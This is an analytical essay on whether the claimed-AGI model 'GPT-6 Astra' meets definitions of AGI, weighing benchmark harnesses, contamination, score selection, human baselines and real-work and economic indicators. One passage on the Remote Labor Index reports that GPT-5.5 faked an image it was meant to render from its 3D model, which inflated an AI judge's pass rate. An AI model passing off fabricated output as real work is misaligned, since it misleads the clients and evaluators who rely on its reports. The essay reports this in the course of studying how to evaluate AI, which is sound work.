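OpenAI had already argued that a bare harness understates what a model can do. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains that the company's staff were puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, since the model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. They found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they turned on two memory features, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote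 only a sixth as much text.

This is a good argument. A person playing an unfamiliar game doesn't forget their plan after each move, and OpenAI trains its models with these features and uses them in ChatGPT. But working out what to write down is also part of learning, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost, but admitted that using different settings for different companies' models makes comparisons less fair. The choice of harness can matter for other companies' models too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 went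 from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

Many news stories, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase in two months.

There is no single correct way to divide the 92-point gap in those stories between the model and the harness, because the benefit of the harness depends on the model. Changing the model first adds 55 points, and changing the harness then adds 37. If the harness changes first and adds 25 points, as it did for Sol on the public games, changing the model then adds 67. The higher score is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to buy access to Astra, since any developer can turn the features on, but measuring progress between models requires using the same harness for both.

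### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

Astra impressed ARC Prize. With OpenAI's adapter at maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games, but that forecast proved wrong within six months. Astra's notes also suggest that it understood what it was doing. It used a shorthand it invented during play to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

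ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games cover a narrow range of skills. Their rules are fixed, every level has a definite goal, and the same action always has the same effect in the same situation. Real work rarely has all these features. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its position is more credible because it raised this objection before seeing the result.

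The AGI Society compared Astra with a much longer list of proposed tests. Its evidence for two of the oldest tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, came only from earlier GPT models. The table also includes the standards that OpenAI, Nvidia and ARC Prize have used.

| Standard | Evidence about Astra at its launch | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter, 62.7% without | Met with the adapter, missed without it |
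| Any skill, learned as efficiently as a person learns it (ARC Prize) | Unfamiliar games only | Mostly untested |
| Imitation game (pass for a person in conversation) | Earlier GPT models only | Untested |
| Lovelace Test (create something the designers cannot account for) | Earlier GPT models only | Untested |
| Coffee test (make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen) | Results from computer work only | Untested |
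| Better than humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Scores on samples of professional tasks | Undecided, because OpenAI has not defined "most" |
| Top-tier scores on professional exams (Nvidia) | No such exams among OpenAI's launch results | Untested |
| Build a $1 billion company (Fridman's question to Huang) | None offered | Untested |

Most of these verdicts are "untested", so the evidence neither confirms nor refutes a claim that Astra is AGI by those standards. Brockman and Huang, who made the claim, could have provided the missing tests with it.

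It also matters which system produced a result. The Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger, unreleased model, not from Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra helped improve a different mathematical result, on the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are no more than 240 apart, and the new figure is 186. "Helped" leaves open how much people contributed. The name Astra also covers more than one system. OpenAI tested a version without the usual safeguards to measure its skill at breaking into software, while the version on public sale refuses such tasks.

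### An uneven profile

Scores from the launch announcement vary widely between subjects.

| Benchmark | Subject | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer use | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% | 37.3% |
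| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 18.1% |
| GeneBench Pro | Biology | 37.1% | 32.3% |

A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean Astra is worse than people at a subject, since the tests differ in difficulty. Most people would score close to zero on FrontierMath Tier 4. To know whether 41.4% on AutomationBench is below human level, we would need human scores on the same tasks under the same conditions, and OpenAI's table has none. Comparing Astra with Sol on the same benchmark is safer. Astra more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench but improved on it by less than six points on Agents' Last Exam.

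Unevenness matters most when a job needs every skill. If a job has five independent steps, and a model gets four of them right 98% of the time and the fifth 41% of the time, its average score is 87%, but it completes the whole job only 38% of the time. Reporting only the average, or only the four strongest skills, will greatly overstate how much of the job the model can take over.

Independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, which TNW summarises, also show mixed results. Astra scored 61 on the firm's broad index, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It did worse than Sol at banking support and at programming for scientists. But it gave false answers much less often on a test of knowledge, with its hallucination rate falling from 92% to 51%. These results don't look like a sudden advance in every kind of ability, though an index that averages many tests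 can hide large gains in a few of them.

### The arguments for and against

Brockman gave his fullest argument to Stratechery. He said that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, and that whether it stores what it learns inside the model or in a file of notes is a detail. He was surprised by how much models could do simply by writing things down. He also stressed that Astra can operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does, so developers no longer need to build a special connection to each program.

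*A Definition of AGI* takes the opposite view of such workarounds. It tests each mental ability separately because a system may use a strength in one to compensate for a weakness in another. By this standard, a model that depends on notes still lacks long-term memory, even if the notes let it finish a game. Which view is better depends on the purpose. An employer mostly cares whether the work gets done, but a forecaster should also care about the missing ability, because notes that work for a game of a few hundred moves may not be enough for a year in a job.

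Musser describes a different argument for generality, made by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived years ago. Agüera y Arcas says that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. If he is right, Astra is just a better example of AGI, which already existed.

Some supporters also complain that critics keep raising the standard. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that Gary Marcus, who had helped develop one definition of AGI, answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage, several of which look more like superintelligence than AGI. That criticism of the list is fair, but it doesn't address Marcus's simpler complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

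Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that there are "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches every human ability, but not the weaker claim that it outperforms people at most paid work, which is closer to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and told Musser that it does only things he could do himself, but faster, though matching his abilities would more than satisfy many definitions of AGI.

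The main objection in Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is that people confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. This objection is very strong against a test of memorised facts but weaker against ARC-AGI-3, because coping with unfamiliar games is a kind of flexibility. The remaining doubt is whether skill at small, orderly games carries over to situations where nobody has fixed the rules or the goal.

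### Whether the training data gave the answers away

A high score means less if the model has already seen the questions, a problem known as contamination. Keeping the questions secret is not always enough. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could train for the two earlier ARC-AGI tests without seeing the hidden tasks. The developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. The testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as grids of numbers, without naming the test or saying which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still used the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

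The foundation tried to make each ARC-AGI-3 game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. This makes memorised solutions much less useful. But outsiders can't tell how many similar games OpenAI's training included, so Astra may have needed more practice than a person to become good at unfamiliar games.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had learned about those flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws that became known between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0%, and Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination from training data may explain much of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could test an older model whose training ended before either group of flaws became public. If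 that model also did much worse on the newer group, difficulty would be at least part of the reason.

### Whether the developer chose the best result

OpenAI changed several of its published scores on launch day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared saved copies of the announcement. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score listed for its rival Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and later back to 87.8%. Astra's listed lead was therefore about 10, 20 or 15 points, depending on when someone read the page.

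OpenAI said that scores normally vary by a few points and that it had corrected the page to give its best estimates. Some changes favoured its rivals. An engineer at another company told Forlini that late changes are common because developers are still adjusting the model and test settings just before a launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under different conditions to get the highest score.

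OpenAI states that its scores are the highest achieved at any level of effort. Choosing the highest score can inflate a result even if nobody cheats. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two points, and effort makes no real difference. The best of six runs will then be, on average, about 2.5 points above the model's typical score. On ARC-AGI-3 the effect was small. The draft announcement OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, and the published announcement used the slightly higher result at high effort.

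Reuel and Hardy also found that OpenAI had not disclosed how many questions its hallucination test contained. Without that number, a reader can't judge how precise the result is. If the test had 100 questions, a measured rate of about 4% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 2% to 10%. With 1,000 questions, the range would be about 3% to 6%.

### Whether the human comparison is fair

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished that level.

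Suppose that ten people try a level and only four finish, in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. The baseline is 35. An agent that finishes in 36 actions falls just short, although it did better than eight of the ten people. The baseline is therefore harder to match than an average player's performance, at least on levels where many people give up. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score 48%. If that estimate is about right for the semi-private games too, Astra scored higher than the average tester even with the standard harness.

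Other differences favour Astra. It could think for as long as it needed before each move, and much more money was spent on each game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, roughly 19 times the $18 or so a person received for a completed game. LEAP's definition of AGI allows no more than five times the cost of human labour. This run measured performance on puzzle games rather than jobs, but an AI that cost 19 times as much as a person for ordinary office work would fail that part of the definition.

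### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A driving test, for example, has good construct validity for driving but very little for general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 has "AGI" in its name, but Walsh told Information Age that it measures one part of general intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to something new. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said, "A high benchmark score can establish strong performance on that benchmark." She argues that no score can show that a system has reached a new category of intelligence until researchers agree on what that category is.

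One way to examine construct validity is to see whether other abilities improve along with the score. If ARC-AGI-3 measured general ability, an eightfold increase should come with large gains on almost every other benchmark. Astra improved greatly on AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench, but hardly at all on GPQA Diamond or Artificial Analysis' broad index. The GPQA result is weak evidence because Sol was already close to the top. The nearly flat index score is better evidence that ARC-AGI-3 measures something narrower than general ability.

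The earlier tests have a more encouraging record. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that ARC-AGI-1 detected an important change in late 2024, when models that reason before answering began to succeed at tasks that bigger models without this ability had failed. These reasoning models later became very useful for programming. A benchmark can therefore give early warning of a real advance even if it doesn't measure everything people mean by intelligence.

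### What saturation shows

Several other models have since matched Astra, or nearly so. These are some of the scores that ARC Prize's *Results* lists for 2026.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
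| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 13 October | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November | 95.8% | 100% |

In this list, GPT-5.6 Sol's score comes from the standard harness and GPT-6 Astra's from OpenAI's adapter, so a graph of the scores would exaggerate the improvement between the two models. Even so, models from three companies scored at least 97% within eleven weeks. Anyone who called Astra AGI because of its ARC-AGI-3 score would have to say the same of the best models from Google and Anthropic.

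Saturation means that the best models can now solve a kind of problem that every leading model failed at in March. It doesn't establish which of them is the most capable, or that they will do well on the next test. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost saturated ARC-AGI-2 when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although the harness was partly responsible for the low score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3.

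ARC Prize is now considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and make open-ended innovations. Models may well start with very low scores again, but most people could not design a better AI system or make an important invention either. A low score would therefore be much weaker evidence against AGI than the scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 were.

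## How to check for effects in work, research and markets

If a system can do most paid work, it should eventually have effects outside tests, some much sooner than others. An evaluator can give the system a real project today, and a client can replace a freelancer with it next month, but a hospital may need ten years to reorganise around it. A missing effect counts against a claim of AGI only if it has had enough time to appear.

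### Real projects

The quickest check is to give AI work that somebody has already paid a person to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's.

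OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, so such a system should pass well over half of a fair sample of projects from that work. Companies don't have to adopt the system first, so the only delay is the time needed to run the test. When the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of its projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Scale Labs' RLI leaderboard with 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Fable 5 passed 38 of 240 projects, so its true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 21%. Anthropic has released stronger models since then.

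Part of the increase came from better test conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project. If it spent that much every time, each accepted project would cost about $950 in computing, counting the rejected attempts, which is more than the average professional charged.

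The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. It adjusted the AI judge to match human verdicts on older models, but the AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI systems are still poor at using such software. People therefore need to check the scores that AI judges give to complex work.

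The results also show a limit to what METR's time horizons can predict. The models were no less successful on projects that take professionals longer. An AI that can complete a week's worth of programming may still fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

OpenAI's GDPval gives much more favourable results. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output. Experts wrote the tasks, such as preparing a price quotation or an investigator's report, and other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. In February 2026 they preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of the comparisons and rated it equal in another 14%. If GDPval represented all paid work, that result would arguably have met the charter's definition of AGI seven months before Astra. But the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index in February 2026 was only 4%.

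Brand and Burnham attribute much of the gap to differences in the tasks. GDPval mostly asks for text and office documents, while the Remote Labor Index mostly asks for images, video, audio and 3D models. In both tests, the worker gets everything needed in one package and can't ask the client questions. A high score on either shows that AI can do well-defined pieces of a job, but an employee also has to find out what the client wants and fit the work to the company's plans.

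A third test, APEX-Agents, makes its tasks messier by hiding the useful documents among files from unrelated projects. Its 480 tasks come from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The best score was 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Mercor has revised the test since then.

The newest models do not lead on every test. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval, in which AI systems compete against one another, and placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 rating points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would win about 44% of their direct comparisons. Epoch AI then gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One research organisation's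 tasks are a small sample, but this result is more relevant to the claim that AGI has arrived than the older freelance scores, because it covers a later version of the model behind the claim.

### Freelance demand

If AI could do most remote work well and cheaply, clients should hire fewer freelancers for it. The drop should appear early, because freelance contracts are short and clients don't have to dismiss anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, and their hourly rate became a better one.

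A fall of 7% over more than three years is far smaller than one would expect if AI could replace most of these people. But cheaper work can create new demand, which would hide some of the replacement. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates work for freelancers, so independent researchers should check that finding.

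### From code to finished software

Programmers adopted AI earlier than most professions, so their output should show its effects sooner. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and software releases by 30%. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately and total use did not rise.

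Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by a weak link: people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with that elasticity is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work AI speeds up, H is the work people still do, and both start at 1. The equal weights are only an illustration. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. If A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. Better coding agents would then add almost nothing until AI also did some of the work in H.

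A system that could do a developer's whole job would also take over the checking and planning, so releases should start to catch up with commits. A company that already uses agents could see this within months. If the gap stayed wide at companies that let AI make every decision, that would be evidence against the claim that AI can do the job. A wide gap is only weak evidence about ability if people still make those decisions because of company rules or habit. The paper appeared in May 2026, so it does not cover models released since.

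Counting an intermediate step can also mislead when people have a target to meet for it. Suppose a firm orders its programmers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, then doubles per developer, and the share that the firm later reverses does not rise. That would be some evidence that quality had held up. But developers can meet a target for pull requests by splitting one change into two, so the firm's releases and sales would be better evidence that output had doubled.

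### Research at AI companies

AI companies can use a new model in their own research before anyone else has access to it. Sarma and colleagues consider the resulting speed-up in research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in ability. They suggest that forecasters who expect AGI to be far away should reconsider if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

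How much AI should speed up research depends on what research needs besides labour. In the formula Cotra uses, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and a hundred times as much labour makes discovery ten times as fast if computing power stays the same. If a company could run AGI cheaply enough to multiply its research labour by a hundred, an outside evaluator should be able to detect the effect within months.

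The largest measured speed-up so far is much smaller. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from catching up with its rivals, not from faster progress in AI as a whole. The index consists of tasks with clear answers, so research that depends on judgement may have sped up less.

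Companies' own statements need care because a company gains from looking fast to investors but may prefer to stay below a threshold in its own safety rules. In a public report in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, but one below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of the report, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall effect exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders would learn more from a published estimate with a range than from a statement that the speed-up is above or below 2.

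OpenAI has offered a description rather than a measurement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said Astra was the automated research intern he had wanted, Latent Space reports. Such impressions can be badly wrong. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial is a reason to measure speed-ups, but AI tools have improved greatly since, so it doesn't show that today's are imaginary.

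### What forecasters think a speed-up would lead to

Even a large speed-up in research might not be visible elsewhere. Shortly after GPT-5's release in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked them for the probability that, before 2029, AI would make as much progress in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

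The two groups gave closer forecasts when told to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts then gave 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. Assuming that AI could beat people at day-long research tasks hardly changed either group's forecast, because many of them already expected it by 2027. Month-long projects are therefore the more informative test for these forecasters.

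The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences. The survey asked about extreme events such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold speed-up raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. Most experts took such a speed-up to mean AGI, while superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to slow its effects. With so few participants, the numbers are only suggestive, but they show why two people can draw different conclusions from an economy with no dramatic changes. The experts would take it as some evidence against a threefold speed-up, while the superforecasters would expect it with or without one.

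### Long-term interest rates

Market prices could reflect AGI before it exists, because they depend on what traders expect. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is the best indicator. People who expect AI to make them much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and people who expect it to kill them also have little reason to save. In both cases, lenders can demand higher rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits and nobody knows which companies will earn those profits.

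The Ramsey rule, a standard result in economics, expresses the argument as

r = ρ + θg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption per person and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. θ measures how quickly extra spending loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, g is 1% and δ is zero, the real rate is 2%. If growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. If growth stays at 1% but the yearly chance of extinction is 5%, the rate is 7%.

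The price of a long-term bond reflects all these possibilities, weighted by how likely traders think they are. With a constant interest rate of 2%, a promise of $1 in 30 years is worth 55 cents today. If growth is certain to jump to 10% after ten years, the promise is worth only 9 cents. A trader who gives the jump a 20% chance would pay 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 9, or about 46 cents, which corresponds to a yield of 2.6%.

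| What traders expect over the next 30 years | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| Growth of 1% a year | 2.0% |
| A 20% chance that growth jumps to 10% after ten years | 2.6% |
| A 50% chance of the same jump | 3.8% |
| The same jump for certain | 8.0% |
| A 20% chance of extinction, otherwise growth of 1% | 2.7% |

The test can therefore detect near-certainty, but not a moderate probability. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.5% in January 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument, and about 2.6% at the end of 2025. That rise is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of AGI in the table, but government borrowing and central bank policy can easily move yields by as much. The US Treasury publishes the yield every working day, so anyone can repeat the comparison. A yield near 8% would suggest that traders were almost sure of a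 boom or a catastrophe, while one between 2% and 3% fits many beliefs about AI.

The test has other weaknesses. Traders may be wrong, as the Metaculus forecasters were about the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who knows better can bet on higher rates, but may wait years for the profit and could not spend it if humanity went extinct. AGI could lower rates for a time if people who feared for their jobs saved more, or if most of the gains went to a few owners who already save heavily. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term yields typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, whereas they should rise if traders increasingly expect a boom or a disaster. Rates can also rise because companies borrow heavily to build data centres, whether or not these ever produce AGI.

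Other market signs are easier to interpret but take longer to appear. One would be a very valuable company run by a handful of people and many AI agents. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, LEAP's median expert gave a 5% chance that three companies with at most five full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. Three such companies would be strong evidence that AI can do most of a firm's work, but their absence in 2027 would be only weak evidence that it can't, since even a very capable company needs time to win customers.

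### Slow adoption or automated research first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that effects on the economy will take decades no matter how quickly models improve. Companies must first turn a model into useful products, and then people and institutions must change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned whole buildings and production lines around them, which took about forty years. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, safety rules slow adoption further.

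The number of hours worked with AI, and how companies organise them, would be a better measure of adoption than the number of users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, but they distinguish trying a tool from relying on it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

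Their argument applies better to the economy as a whole than to AI companies, because a company can automate its own research without waiting for customers, regulators or old factories to change. On the opposite view, which the AI Futures Project's models share, AI could therefore make research many times faster while most offices changed little. METR's findings at Anthropic and the small fall in freelance demand fit that order of events. They would also fit if AI is a very good programming tool but the speed-up soon runs into a shortage of computing power or good ideas. Readers can distinguish these possibilities by checking whether the speed-up keeps growing through 2027 and whether it extends to research without clear answers.

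Adoption lags can explain why productivity statistics haven't moved, but not why a model fails a project that an evaluator gives it directly. The effects of AI may also build gradually, without a sudden break in the figures. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers and found that AI was improving gradually across a wide range of text-based tasks, with little sign of abrupt jumps in a few of them.

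### Which missing effects count against a claim

Suppose a company says it is selling the public a system that does most paid computer work better than people. The lags below are rough judgements based on how many other people have to act before each effect appears.

| Indicator | What the claim predicts | Possible lag | If the effect is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real projects, judged by people | Passes well over half | Weeks | Counts strongly against the claim |
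| Work at a company that gives AI full control | Finished output rises almost as fast as code | Months | Counts against it |
| Speed of the developer's own research | A large and growing increase | Months to a year | Counts against it, unless computing power is the limit |
| Freelance demand | A large fall in exposed work | One to two years | Counts weakly against it |
| Very valuable companies with a few employees | Several appear | Several years | Fails to confirm it |
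| National productivity and employment | Clear changes | Five years to several decades | Fails to confirm it |
| Long-term real interest rates | Depends on what traders believe | None, if traders believe the claim | Fails to confirm it |

By this standard, the evidence up to December 2026 counts against the company's claim, mainly because the best models did not meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Public tests could not refute a different claim, that a company has an unreleased system of this kind. Only evaluators with access to that system could check this claim, by giving the system real projects and measuring how fast the company's research was moving.
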